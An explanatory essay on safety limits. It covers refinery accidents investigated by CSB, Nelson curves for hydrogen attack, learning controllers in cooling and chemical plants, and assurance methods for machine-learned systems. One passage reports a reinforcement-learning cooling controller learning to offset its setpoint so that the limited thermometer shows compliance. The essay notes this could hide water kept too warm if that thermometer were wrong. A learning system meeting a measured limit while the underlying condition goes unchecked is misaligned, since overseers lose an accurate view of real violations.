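A robotaxi company has to work out for itself how a careful driver behaves near a school bus. Refinery engineers, by contrast, set limits on temperature, pressure and flow using laboratory measurements of how steel weakens with heat and the industry's decades of experience with similar equipment. Even so, accident investigators keep finding plants where a limit was missing, or where equipment failed while operating within its limits.

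### How a plant's limits fit together

A fired heater at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, shows how engineers arrange limits in layers. Burners heat metal tubes that carry diesel and hydrogen under pressure. The designers chose a metal and wall thickness that can hold that pressure up to a design limit of 1,120°F (604°C). Well above that temperature, the tubes become too weak for the pressure inside them.

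The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate. According to its report *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025), Marathon's standards add two operating limits. When a reading reaches the normal operating limit, an alarm sounds, and operators look for the cause and try to bring the process back within the limit. At the "Not-to-Exceed" limit, which the industry also calls a safe operating limit, they must stop looking for the cause and take a prescribed action, such as shutting the heater down.

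An automatic trip acts without waiting for the operators. The one at Martinez was meant to shut off all the burners if too little liquid flowed to the heater. Engineers grade protective functions like this one by safety integrity level (SIL).

An alarm must sound early enough for people to respond before damage occurs. If a temperature rises by r degrees a minute and operators need t minutes, the alarm must be set at least r × t degrees below the damage point, plus an allowance for sensor error. On the night the heater failed, tubes in its upper part passed 790°F at about 11.30 pm, and the hottest had passed 1,700°F by 12.20 am, an average rise of about 18°F a minute. Marathon expected operators to respond to an emergency alarm within five minutes, during which the tubes would have heated by about 90°F.

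The normal operating limit for the lower tubes was 1,100°F, only 20°F below the design temperature. If the temperature rises at 18°F a minute, that limit gives about one minute's warning before the tubes reach the design temperature. The CSB thought a limit of 880°F would have been more appropriate, which would give about 13 minutes.

### Limits that were missing or that nobody acted on

The Martinez plant had been an oil refinery, and in November 2023 Marathon was starting up a unit there for the first time on renewable diesel. Someone had left open a valve that let much of the liquid bypass the heater. The low-flow trip did not shut the heater down, because its flow meter was upstream of the bypass and still showed plenty of flow. Covers also blocked the air inlets of two of the four lit burners, and some of the fuel probably burned higher up, around the upper tubes.

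| Reading | Normal operating limit | Not-to-Exceed limit | On the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal of the upper tubes | 790°F | None | Up to about 1,700°F |
| Metal of the lower tubes | 1,100°F | None | Above 1,100°F |
| Liquid leaving the tubes | 730°F | 1,100°F | Stayed below 1,100°F |

Nine of the heater's 13 temperature alarms were active by the end, and all nine called for troubleshooting. The operators followed their procedures for almost an hour. They increased the flow, adjusted the air and finally sent a colleague to turn off burners by hand. A tube burst while he stood beside the heater, burning more than 80 per cent of his body. The operators could have shut the heater down from the control room, but they told CSB that they had carried on because no Not-to-Exceed alarm had sounded. Marathon had not set a Not-to-Exceed limit for tube temperature, and its corporate standards did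 not require one.

The low-flow trip had a clear constraint, and the plant satisfied it the whole time the tubes were overheating. The constraint was invalid because it applied to the flow at the meter rather than in the tubes.

Marathon had missed two chances to notice this. In 2022 a team doing a hazard and operability study considered what would happen if someone left that valve open. The team assumed that extra material would flow towards the heater rather than away from it, and recorded no hazardous consequences. Three years earlier, the company had told its refineries to look for heater bypasses after liquid bypassed a heater in the same way at its Detroit refinery. The Martinez refinery checked 41 heaters and listed 14 with bypasses, but this heater was not among them.

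After the accident, Marathon lowered the Not-to-Exceed limit for the liquid leaving the tubes to 850°F. According to CSB, an alarm at that limit would have sounded less than two minutes before the tube burst. CSB wants limits on the temperature of the metal itself, with instructions on when to stop troubleshooting and move people away. Marathon has also installed equipment that continuously measures oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane inside the heater, which CSB has accepted as a response to one of its recommendations.

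A written safe operating limit does not help if operators don't know what it is for. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) found that the factory had safe operating limits for the reactor's temperature and pressure, and that its procedures required everyone to evacuate if the reactor exceeded them. But the reactor had no alarm at either limit, and the operators had too little training on them. When the reactor passed both limits, they stayed inside to find the fault. CSB has since recommended initial and refresher training on what to do when a process passes its limits.

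The fault was a vent valve stuck shut. An emergency relief system opened at 75 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure the reactor was rated for, yet the pressure climbed to 237. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the explosion. The factory's managers had not realised that a sugar ingredient could decompose faster and faster as it heated itself. Laboratory tests described in CSB's *Investigation Update* (2025) showed that this could happen even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure. Safety therefore depended on venting gas and removing heat as well as keeping the reactor within that range.

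### A curve drawn from failures

The oil industry had a limit for the danger that killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in April 2010, but the steel probably failed while operating within that limit.

At high temperatures and pressures, hydrogen atoms enter carbon steel and combine with its carbon to form methane. The trapped methane opens tiny cracks that can join up and severely weaken the steel. Since 1970 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, has published a guide to avoiding this damage. Its Nelson curves show the highest temperature that engineers should allow for each type of steel at a given hydrogen partial pressure, which is the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen. Engineers treated any combination of temperature and hydrogen partial pressure below a steel's curve as safe.

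On the night of the accident, workers were putting one bank of heat exchangers back into service after cleaning. An exchanger in the neighbouring bank, which was still running, burst and released hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500°F (260°C). The mixture ignited. The start-up procedure called for one outside operator, but seven people were there, partly because the valves were difficult to turn and the exchangers often leaked. Both Tesoro's *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) and CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) attributed the rupture to hydrogen attack. CSB estimated that the part that burst had operated below the Nelson curve for carbon steel.

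The curves are based on past failures, plotted at conditions that companies reported themselves. CSB called those conditions ill-defined and inconsistent. If an exchanger cracks where the metal is at 450°F, but the company reports 500°F, the temperature of the gas entering it, the failure is plotted 50 degrees too high. Anyone who draws the curve just below that point will allow temperatures at which steel has already failed.

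The record is also incomplete, because a failure appears on the chart only if somebody finds it, recognises the cause and reports it. Even with perfect reporting, a line based on the coolest failure so far will tend to move down as more failures occur. Suppose engineers have 19 failures at the same hydrogen pressure. If the next one is equally likely to take any place in the temperature ranking, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the coolest.

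Two dimensions may not be enough to define the limit, because the damage builds up over time and concentrates where the metal is under stress, especially near welds that haven't been heat-treated to relieve the stress. The Anacortes exchanger was nearly forty years old and had untreated welds. API had warned engineers in a 2008 technical report not to expect "a simple boundary between safe and unsafe operating conditions".

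CSB's estimate that the exchanger ran below the curve is uncertain too. Tesoro could have measured temperatures between the exchangers in each bank but had not. CSB reconstructed them with a computer model and had to assume how deposits had built up in the tubes. It had enough data to do this only for 2007 to 2010. The refinery built the unit in 1972, so the steel may have been hotter at some time before 2007.

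Other refinery incidents provide stronger evidence against the curve. CSB learned of at least eight recent ones in which carbon steel had reportedly suffered hydrogen attack below it, and in 2011 API issued an alert about several such cases. These reports may contain the same kind of errors as the original data, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Tesoro's safety margin required an inspection for hydrogen attack if conditions came within 25°F, or 25 pounds per square inch, of the curve. But its consultants compared the curve mainly with the original design temperatures, which were lower than CSB's estimates. CSB estimated that the hottest section of the exchanger had at times been above the curve, so a thermometer there would probably have led to an inspection. The inspectors might still have missed the damage, because the cracks can be microscopic and confined to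 small areas.

### How the industry responded

CSB's draft report of January 2014 criticised API's guide as well as Tesoro. The guide used "should" 27 times and "shall" only once, so a refinery could follow it without checking its real operating temperatures. Seba (2014) reported for Reuters that Tesoro acknowledged the investigators' efforts but pointed to staff turnover at the agency. API, other trade bodies and the steelworkers' union sent comments, and CSB made several substantial revisions, according to Claims Journal's *Final Report on Tesoro Explosion Released* (2014). The final version still called for a much stricter limit, which would ban carbon steel wherever the temperature exceeds 400°F (204°C) and the hydrogen partial pressure exceeds 50 pounds per square inch.

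API revised the guide in 2016 and added a separate, lower curve for carbon steel with welds that have not been heat-treated. That August, CSB (2016) issued a safety alert, whose findings appear in CSB's *Preventive Maintenance*. CSB noted that the earlier curves had left out several failures below the line, and it kept 400°F and 50 pounds per square inch as the point where carbon steel becomes susceptible.

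API's revision accounts for one more cause of cracking, but engineers must still rely on a line drawn from past failures. CSB would prefer refineries to use high-chromium steel, which resists hydrogen far better, so that the line's position matters less. That is safer, but it may mean replacing carbon steel that would never have cracked. How much a refinery should spend to remove the uncertainty depends on how much risk is acceptable.

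### A learning controller for cooling

Some plants now use controllers that learn from experience, and these need limits that a computer can apply every few minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The controller ran the machinery that chills water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its task was to use as little energy as possible.

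Trane and the buildings' managers supplied the limits, working with the developers to draw up 59 on the controller's actions, such as the highest temperature it may set for a chiller, and 24 on sensor readings. The managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but none of them had ever had to list all the rules in advance. One upper limit on a temperature was a formula with six quantities, some of which the managers could change.

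The first list of limits was wrong in places. Some limits conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the old controller took routinely, and Trane agreed to relax them. Small violations of the sensor limits were acceptable, but the developers found it very hard to get anyone to say how much energy a violation was worth. They therefore used limits that apply at every step instead of a cost and a threshold.

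Every five minutes, the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the limits on actions. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The controller discards a combination unless

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2 and a spread of 0.5 passes, because the total is 44.7, but with a spread of 1.0 it fails. From those that remain, the controller usually picks the one that should use least energy.

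This margin is modest. If the true reading varied around the average prediction in a bell curve with the same spread, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. The networks may also agree and all be wrong. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee the limits on actions but not those on sensor readings.

The building's management system checked each of the new controller's actions and could change it before passing it to the machinery. The old rule-based controller took over if the new one broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Trane and the developers could each switch the new controller off, but only Trane could switch it back on.

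The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues, who developed the new controller, compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling, and report energy savings of about 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the other building. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, and neither trial covered a whole year. The new controller broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old one. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

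The controller also learned to work around a faulty sensor. At one site, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, to which the 45°F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main thermometer showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main thermometer is accurate. If it read 2°F too low, the controller would keep the water too warm without recording a violation. Similarly, an oxygen controller would keep a patient's oxygen too low without recording a violation if its oximeter read too high.

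*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes this work as two field experiments and not as a broad, lasting rollout.

### A learning controller in a chemical plant

Yokogawa (2022), an automation company, and the chemical maker JSR announced that a learning controller had run a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant on its own for 35 days. Ordinary automatic control could not handle this operation, so staff had adjusted the valves by hand. The test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. The companies also said that the controller had coped with the complex conditions needed to maintain product quality, as Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022) reported.

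Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after it ran the column for almost a year. Yokogawa's later article, *"A world's first" is now routine*, presents this kind of control as everyday practice at the plant.

A year of use is good evidence that the controller can do the job, but much weaker evidence for the companies' claim that the first test confirmed such AI can be "safely applied in an actual plant". By the rule of three used for driverless cars, 35 days without an accident rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only accident rates above about one every twelve days. A year without one would rule out rates above about one every four months. Plant owners usually want serious accidents to be thousands of times rarer than that, so they still depend on relief valves and automatic trips that work independently of the controller.

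### Plants and roads

Engineers who disagree about when a heater tube will burst can heat a piece of it until it does, but no similar test can show how slowly a careful driver should pass a school. Teams of risk analysts give very different estimates of how often equipment will fail, but they have much less room to disagree about how hot a given steel can get before it fails. Plant owners can also control who comes near their equipment and train those people, whereas a car shares the road with anyone.

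A wrong limit can last much longer in a plant than in a vehicle fleet, though. Waymo's school bus fault showed up within weeks of a software release because the cars encounter school buses often, and the company could then update its fleet in days. API had been publishing its guide for 41 years when it issued the alert about carbon steel failing below the curve. A refinery that wants to act on such an alert has to find out how hot each exchanger really gets, and may have to rebuild them one at a time.

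## What can be claimed for a learning system when the limit is uncertain

Some refinery steel has cracked while operating below the Nelson curve, and so within its limit. A learning controller that kept the steel within that limit perfectly would not have prevented the cracking. An assurance case, or safety case, therefore has to support two claims about every constraint: that the system keeps to it (the obedience claim), and that keeping to it holds the risk at an acceptable level (the validity claim).

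Engineers can support the obedience claim with tests, proofs and software that blocks forbidden actions. These do little for the validity claim.

### What perfect obedience is worth

The total risk is the sum of the harm that happens while the system obeys and the harm that happens when it doesn't:

P(harm) = P(harm | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(harm | broken) × P(broken),

where the bar means "given that the constraint was". Suppose a car breaks its constraint once in 100,000 trips, a breach causes harm one time in ten, and harm follows once in 10,000 trips even when the car obeys. In ten million trips there will be about 100 breaches, which cause 10 harms, and about 1,000 harms on the other trips. If the developers eliminated every breach, the total would fall from 1,010 to 1,000, or by about 1 per cent.

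The same effort would be worthwhile for a car that broke the constraint more often. If it did so on one trip in 100, perfect compliance would remove about 91 per cent of the harm. Before deciding what to work on, developers therefore need to know how often harm occurs on trips without a breach, which a log of breaches doesn't show.

The identity gives the number of harms but not their causes. Some of the 1,000 harms may have happened because another driver ran into the car, and no limit on the car's own passing distance would have prevented those. Changing a limit helps only with harms that depend on the quantity it limits, so somebody has to sort the harms by cause.

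A low overall risk can also hide a high risk to one group. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, gives the example of a car that is more likely to misclassify road workers. Suppose one trip in 1,000 passes roadworks and those trips carry ten times the usual risk. The fleet's overall risk rises by only 0.9 per cent, but Burton doubts that a court or the public would tolerate the extra risk to road workers. He would state the main claims of a safety case in terms of safe driving behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and use statistics to support them.

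### Showing that a system keeps to its limit

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is the best-known method for assuring machine-learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using software that detects stop signs. Testers who did not develop the software try it on difficult pictures, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light.

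Engineers can sometimes add a proof. If they describe fog as a mathematical change to a picture, a program can prove that fog below a certain density will not change the software's answer for any picture in the test set. The proof covers only those pictures and that description of fog. Paterson and colleagues note that such methods do not yet work on networks as large as those in many industrial products.

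A run-time filter checks each action just before the machine takes it. Tomashevskiy's filter for simulated driving generates many possible sequences of steering and braking and uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict where each would lead. It discards any sequence that might bring the car too close to another vehicle in the worst traffic it is programmed to treat as plausible. It then chooses the remaining sequence that makes the best progress, or brakes if none remains. Such a filter can stay in place when developers retrain the controller behind it.

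Filters and proofs both depend on a description of the world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, warns that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if the machine has misread its surroundings or an action doesn't have the expected effect. It also cites a study of software agents in which blocking unsafe actions sometimes stopped the agent from finishing its task.

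### What the assurance methods assume about the limit

AMLAS starts from safety requirements that somebody else has already written, and its argument template explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right ones. In its example, the software must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and the software must locate real signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position.

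The 80-metre figure depends on the car's speed and braking. With a one-second response and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 71 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 106 metres from 50 mph. Software that met the requirement perfectly would therefore be too late at 50 mph.

Developers next turn these requirements into a score for training. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors in one number, and set the minimum at 0.90. A detector might reach 0.90 with few false alarms but too many missed signs, so they want developers to show that the score guarantees all three requirements. Experts can review this step, or engineers can simulate a car whose software only just meets the score and observe how it behaves.

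The method does include a way to find out later that a requirement was wrong. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks whether the component meets its requirements in use, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that cast doubt on the requirements themselves. They cite software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once it was in use, it emerged that the software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. The original hazard analysis had missed this hazard, so the analysis was re-evaluated.

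Much of the difficulty comes before training. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, York has since published SACE, a companion method that covers the whole system and the people and objects around it.

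UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not set an acceptable level of risk. It calls for developers to attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, to the claims in the case. Crossing a threshold casts doubt on the claim. A developer could attach an indicator to the validity claim by counting cyclists who fall while the car is keeping its required distance. Indicators that counted only breaches of that distance would not test whether the distance is enough.

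ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, so an error in the vehicle's requirements passes down to the component, as it does in AMLAS.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function guarding equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. A fuller specification, TS 22440, is in development, and the comment period for a draft of its third part, on examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

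A conventional safety function, such as a relief valve, is often the easiest to assure because engineers can analyse it without understanding the controller. But someone still has to justify the valve's set pressure.

### From an aircraft's safety target to a single image

An engineer can sometimes calculate the performance a learned component needs from a target for the whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides that allowance among the parts of the system and allows the detection software a 1 in 5,000 chance of missing a sign.

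The software examines 12 images during the approach and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This comes to 1 in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the chance of failure to about 1 in 20,000. A rather unreliable detector can thus meet a strict target, because it gets 12 chances.

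The images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose glare hides the sign completely on one approach in ten and the software finds it in every image on the other nine. The software misses 10 per cent of images, as the requirement allows, but it also misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai answers that the assumption of independence is used only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the software against all of them, including the overall target of 1 missed sign in 5,000, using realistic sequences of images. That is sound, but it means meeting the per-image requirement alone proves little. Testers would need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to confirm the overall target with 95 per cent confidence.

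Pai did not train or test a detector, and left false alarms for later work. The calculation also takes the target as given. The effects of a missed warning count as minor because pilots are supposed to be looking for the signs themselves. If pilots came to rely on the warnings and looked less, a missed warning would matter more, and the software could still meet its requirement even though the requirement had become too weak.

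### Failures that change the requirement

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes REAL, a method in which engineers use failures to question requirements as well as software. It starts from an old formula in requirements engineering, which says that the specified system S should satisfy the requirements R under assumptions D about the surroundings. When a test fails, engineers can change the system, revise the requirement, or narrow the stated conditions in which the requirement applies.

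They tried this on simulated automatic braking. Ordinary object-detection software consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Engineers then tried several repairs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | 17 per cent better average precision, but some late braking |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100 per cent to none in normal weather |
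| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking at 30 per cent confidence, full braking above 85 per cent | Collisions with children fell from 100 to 8 per cent |

The 8 per cent figure comes from two collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because a car at 30 mph travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

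Finally, the researchers revised the requirement itself to specify limits on visibility, thresholds for confidence and processing time, and how hard the car must brake when its confidence is low. This step needs the most care, because if engineers decide that dense fog is outside the system's intended conditions, collisions in dense fog stop counting as failures even though the car is as dangerous as before. In REAL, engineers separate genuine failures from tests of unrealistic conditions, and the researchers kept moderate fog in scope because cars plausibly encounter it. But no outside stakeholders took part in the study, so it doesn't show how people with different interests would settle such a question. The researchers also didn't compare REAL with another method.

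The simulator could reveal a bad requirement only because it recorded collisions separately from detection scores. To check a requirement for an insulin controller, engineers would need records of seizures and kidney damage as well as glucose readings.

### What engineers can do, and what it costs

The simplest response to an uncertain limit is to add a margin. That works for a vessel's temperature, where cooler is nearly always safer, though the plant may produce less. It works less well when both high and low values are harmful. If an insulin controller must keep glucose 20 mg/dL inside the limits of 70 and 180, its permitted range shrinks from 110 to 70 mg/dL, and the dosing needed to stay within it could itself cause low blood glucose. Leaving a wider gap for cyclists can also create danger if the car waits so long to pass that the drivers behind it overtake dangerously.

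Developers can also narrow the operational design domain to conditions where the limit is well supported. A robotaxi company might stay off roads with heavy lorry traffic until somebody has studied how a lorry's draught affects cyclists. Customers would lose the service on those roads, and some would drive themselves, perhaps less safely. The car must also detect when it is leaving its domain. Paterson and colleagues consider it particularly hard to describe an open environment completely, so some dangerous conditions may be inside the boundary because nobody thought to exclude them.

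*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, suggests that developers could use several safety specifications at once, or give each a probability. Suppose engineers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the risk to a cyclist climbs steeply once a car passes within 1.5 metres, and a 20 per cent chance that the threshold is 2 metres. A car that leaves 1.6 metres then has a 20 per cent chance of being too close. If the engineers will accept only a 5 per cent chance, the car has to leave at least 2 metres.

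This is a reasonable way to handle a dispute about facts, but it makes little sense for a dispute about values. If 80 per cent of people are content with 1.5 metres, that does not make the other 20 per cent probably wrong. Obeying all the candidate limits avoids choosing between them, but the strictest one then always applies, and conflicting limits may leave the controller with no permitted action.

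Handing control to a person helps when the person knows something that the machine doesn't, as when a nurse can see that an oximeter has slipped off a baby's foot. It doesn't help when nobody knows where harm begins. Handing over also takes time. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction and needs another 20 to brake. If detection has to happen within 85 metres of the sign, that leaves the software only about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The person can also be wrong, as when a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

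A staged release reduces the number of people who can be harmed if the limit is wrong. The company starts with a few vehicles or patients and expands if the results are good. If the acceptable rate of harm is 1 in 10,000 trips, then by the rule of three, the first stage needs 30,000 trips without harm. But if the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, that many trips will harm three people on average. Pedestrians, unlike patients, usually can't agree to be part of an early stage. Good results in summer also don't justify expanding to winter driving.

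The remaining response is to monitor the system for evidence that the limit is wrong. The company has to record harms on trips when the system stayed within the limit, and should decide beforehand how many would make it reconsider. Suppose it believes that harm follows one in 100,000 such trips, and agrees to review the limit if it records four or more harms in 100,000 of them. If the belief is right, there is about a 2 per cent chance of a needless review. If the true rate is ten times higher, there is a 99 per cent chance that the harms will trigger a review.

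By then, about ten people will have been harmed. Counting near misses gives an earlier warning, but only if near misses rise and fall with injuries. The record must also come from a separate instrument, because a faulty sensor can't be used to detect its own error.

These responses work best together. A narrow domain and a modest margin can protect people while a company gathers evidence in stages, and monitoring gives it a reason to loosen or tighten the limit later. The others are not good substitutes for monitoring, because without it a wrong limit may stay in place for the life of the product.

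### How a valid limit becomes wrong

A limit can become invalid even if its value doesn't change and the system stays within it. This can happen when the mix of operating conditions changes. Suppose the risk on a trip within the limit is 1 in 100,000 on dry roads and 1 in 2,000 on ice. If 1 per cent of trips are on icy roads, the overall risk per trip is about 1.5 in 100,000. If the company expands northwards and 10 per cent of trips are on icy roads, the risk is 5.9 in 100,000, about four times as high.

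The risk within each condition can change too. Brakes wear, and patients' bodies respond differently to insulin as they age. People also adapt to machines. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a good test record might no longer apply if human drivers got used to automated cars and became more aggressive around them. A following distance that was safe when other drivers kept away might then be too short. The tolerable level of risk may also fall as technology improves, even if the risk itself doesn't change.

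Tomashevskiy tested whether a controller can adjust to changing conditions in advance. The program infers from recent driving how dense and aggressive the traffic is, forecasts how this will change, and predicts a cautious figure for the car's future clearance. In the main test, simulated cars merged onto a motorway, and conditions had a 30 per cent chance of changing between one run and the next:

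| Type of constraint | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 19.36 |
| Fixed | 6.72% | 27.52 |
| Adjusted to present traffic | 2.74% | 16.33 |
| Forecast | 2.03% | 15.75 |
| Forecast, with its uncertainty calibrated | 0.21% | 13.78 |

Calibration here means widening the forecast's range until it would have covered a chosen share of recent outcomes. The cars with a fixed constraint kept the greatest distance but collided 32 times as often as those with the calibrated forecast. Ranking the controllers by distance would have put the safest one last, even though distance seems an obvious measure of safety.

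The evidence is still thin, as it comes from simulation with three training runs per setting, and one of the paper's summaries looks unreliable. For merging, the summary gives average collision rates of 14.76 per cent without the safety system and 1.88 per cent with it, but the detailed results average 11.76 and 0.34 per cent. The summary lists those lower figures under a different road layout, so Tomashevskiy may have mislabelled the rows.

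Forecasting can anticipate only changes that follow a pattern. The method adapts the prediction, but the designer still chooses how much clearance is enough. A changing limit is also harder to audit, because an investigator has to find out which limit applied at the moment of a crash.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that software can check as the model changes. Such an agent could detect when it was departing from its specification, but this would not enable it to detect errors in the specification itself.

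### Can a proof supply the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that systems capable of serious harm should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their "guaranteed safe" approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification according to the model.

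About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Some cite this precedent to argue that testing alone cannot provide comparable confidence in a learning system.

They say that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, though theoretical proposals exist and engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. *When the World Is the Test Suite* is more cautious about formal methods in general, because their guarantees hold only relative to the specification and the model, and writing a correct specification is prone to error. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the stronger claims for formal verification, argued in 2024 that proofs are about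 symbols, and that our models and measurements of the physical world are not detailed enough for a proof to cover most real hazards.

What a proof can show depends on whether the specification limits a measured quantity or the harm itself. A verifier can check a requirement such as "keep glucose above 70" fairly easily, but the proof doesn't show that 70 is the right limit. A requirement such as "cause no more than one seizure in 1,000 patient-years" directly limits the harm people care about, so nobody has to choose a glucose limit. But the world model must then predict seizures from glucose, insulin and the patient's history, which moves the uncertainty from the specification to the model.

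A prediction about seizures can be an improvement because evidence can contradict it, but it still needs that evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to overestimate danger where its predictions are uncertain. This keeps the guarantee from overstating safety, but it can make a machine too cautious to be useful. A proof also cannot establish that one seizure in 1,000 patient-years is the right limit.

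Proving safety in a model looks practical for a robot arm in a fenced cell, where harm depends mostly on force, speed and position. For a car passing a cyclist, the proof would currently rest on a model whose most important parts, such as how the cyclist will swerve, are still guesses.

### Who should sign, and what they should write down

The reason for a dispute should determine who settles it. If experts disagree about a fact, such as the temperature at which a tube weakens, an independent assessor who knows the subject can judge whether the chosen figure is defensible. If people agree on the facts but not on how much risk is worth taking, the assessor has no better claim to decide than anyone else.

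An insulin user bears the risk herself, so she and her doctor can choose within a range that the manufacturer has tested. When the risk falls on outsiders, such as cyclists, a public authority that answers to them should decide. This is slower, and the authority will usually depend on the manufacturer for data, but otherwise the company that profits from a smaller safety margin would choose how much danger other people face.

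A named senior manager should still sign for the company, and should not be someone whose bonus depends on the release date. The University of York recommends AMLAS to boards as a source of "assurance and confidence". A board also needs to see the doubts, because it can't knowingly accept a risk that nobody has described to it.

An auditor who arrives two years later will need to know what people believed when they set the limit. For a car that overtakes cyclists, the record might look like this:

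| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The limit, and when it applied | 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph, from software release 14 |
| What it should achieve | No more than one fall in a million passes |
| Evidence and its gaps | Measurements on dry roads; none in strong wind |
| Assumptions, and what would show them false | Cyclists rarely swerve more than 0.5 metres; roadside cameras show otherwise |
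| Alternatives rejected, and why | 2 metres, because the car would wait too long on narrow streets |
| Dissent | One engineer expects at least five falls in a million passes |
| When to reconsider, and who decides | After four falls, or one year; the licensing authority |

The dissenting engineer's objection is most useful when stated as a prediction, because monitoring can then show whether she was right. If her objection is about values, for instance that cyclists shouldn't bear any extra risk to make journeys faster, counting falls won't settle the disagreement. The record should then identify it as a disagreement about values, and include who overruled her and on what authority.

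Recording assumptions also lets reviewers check them. The team that studied Marathon's heater overlooked the bypass hazard because it assumed the wrong direction of flow. If the team had written this assumption next to its conclusion, a reviewer could have checked the direction against a drawing of the pipes.

Companies have a reason to leave warnings out of such records. If the feared accident happens, a written warning that managers overruled is powerful evidence against the company in court, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. Regulators could counter this by making the record a condition of approval and treating a missing record as a fault in itself. Even then, engineers will record their doubts candidly only if doing so doesn't damage their careers.
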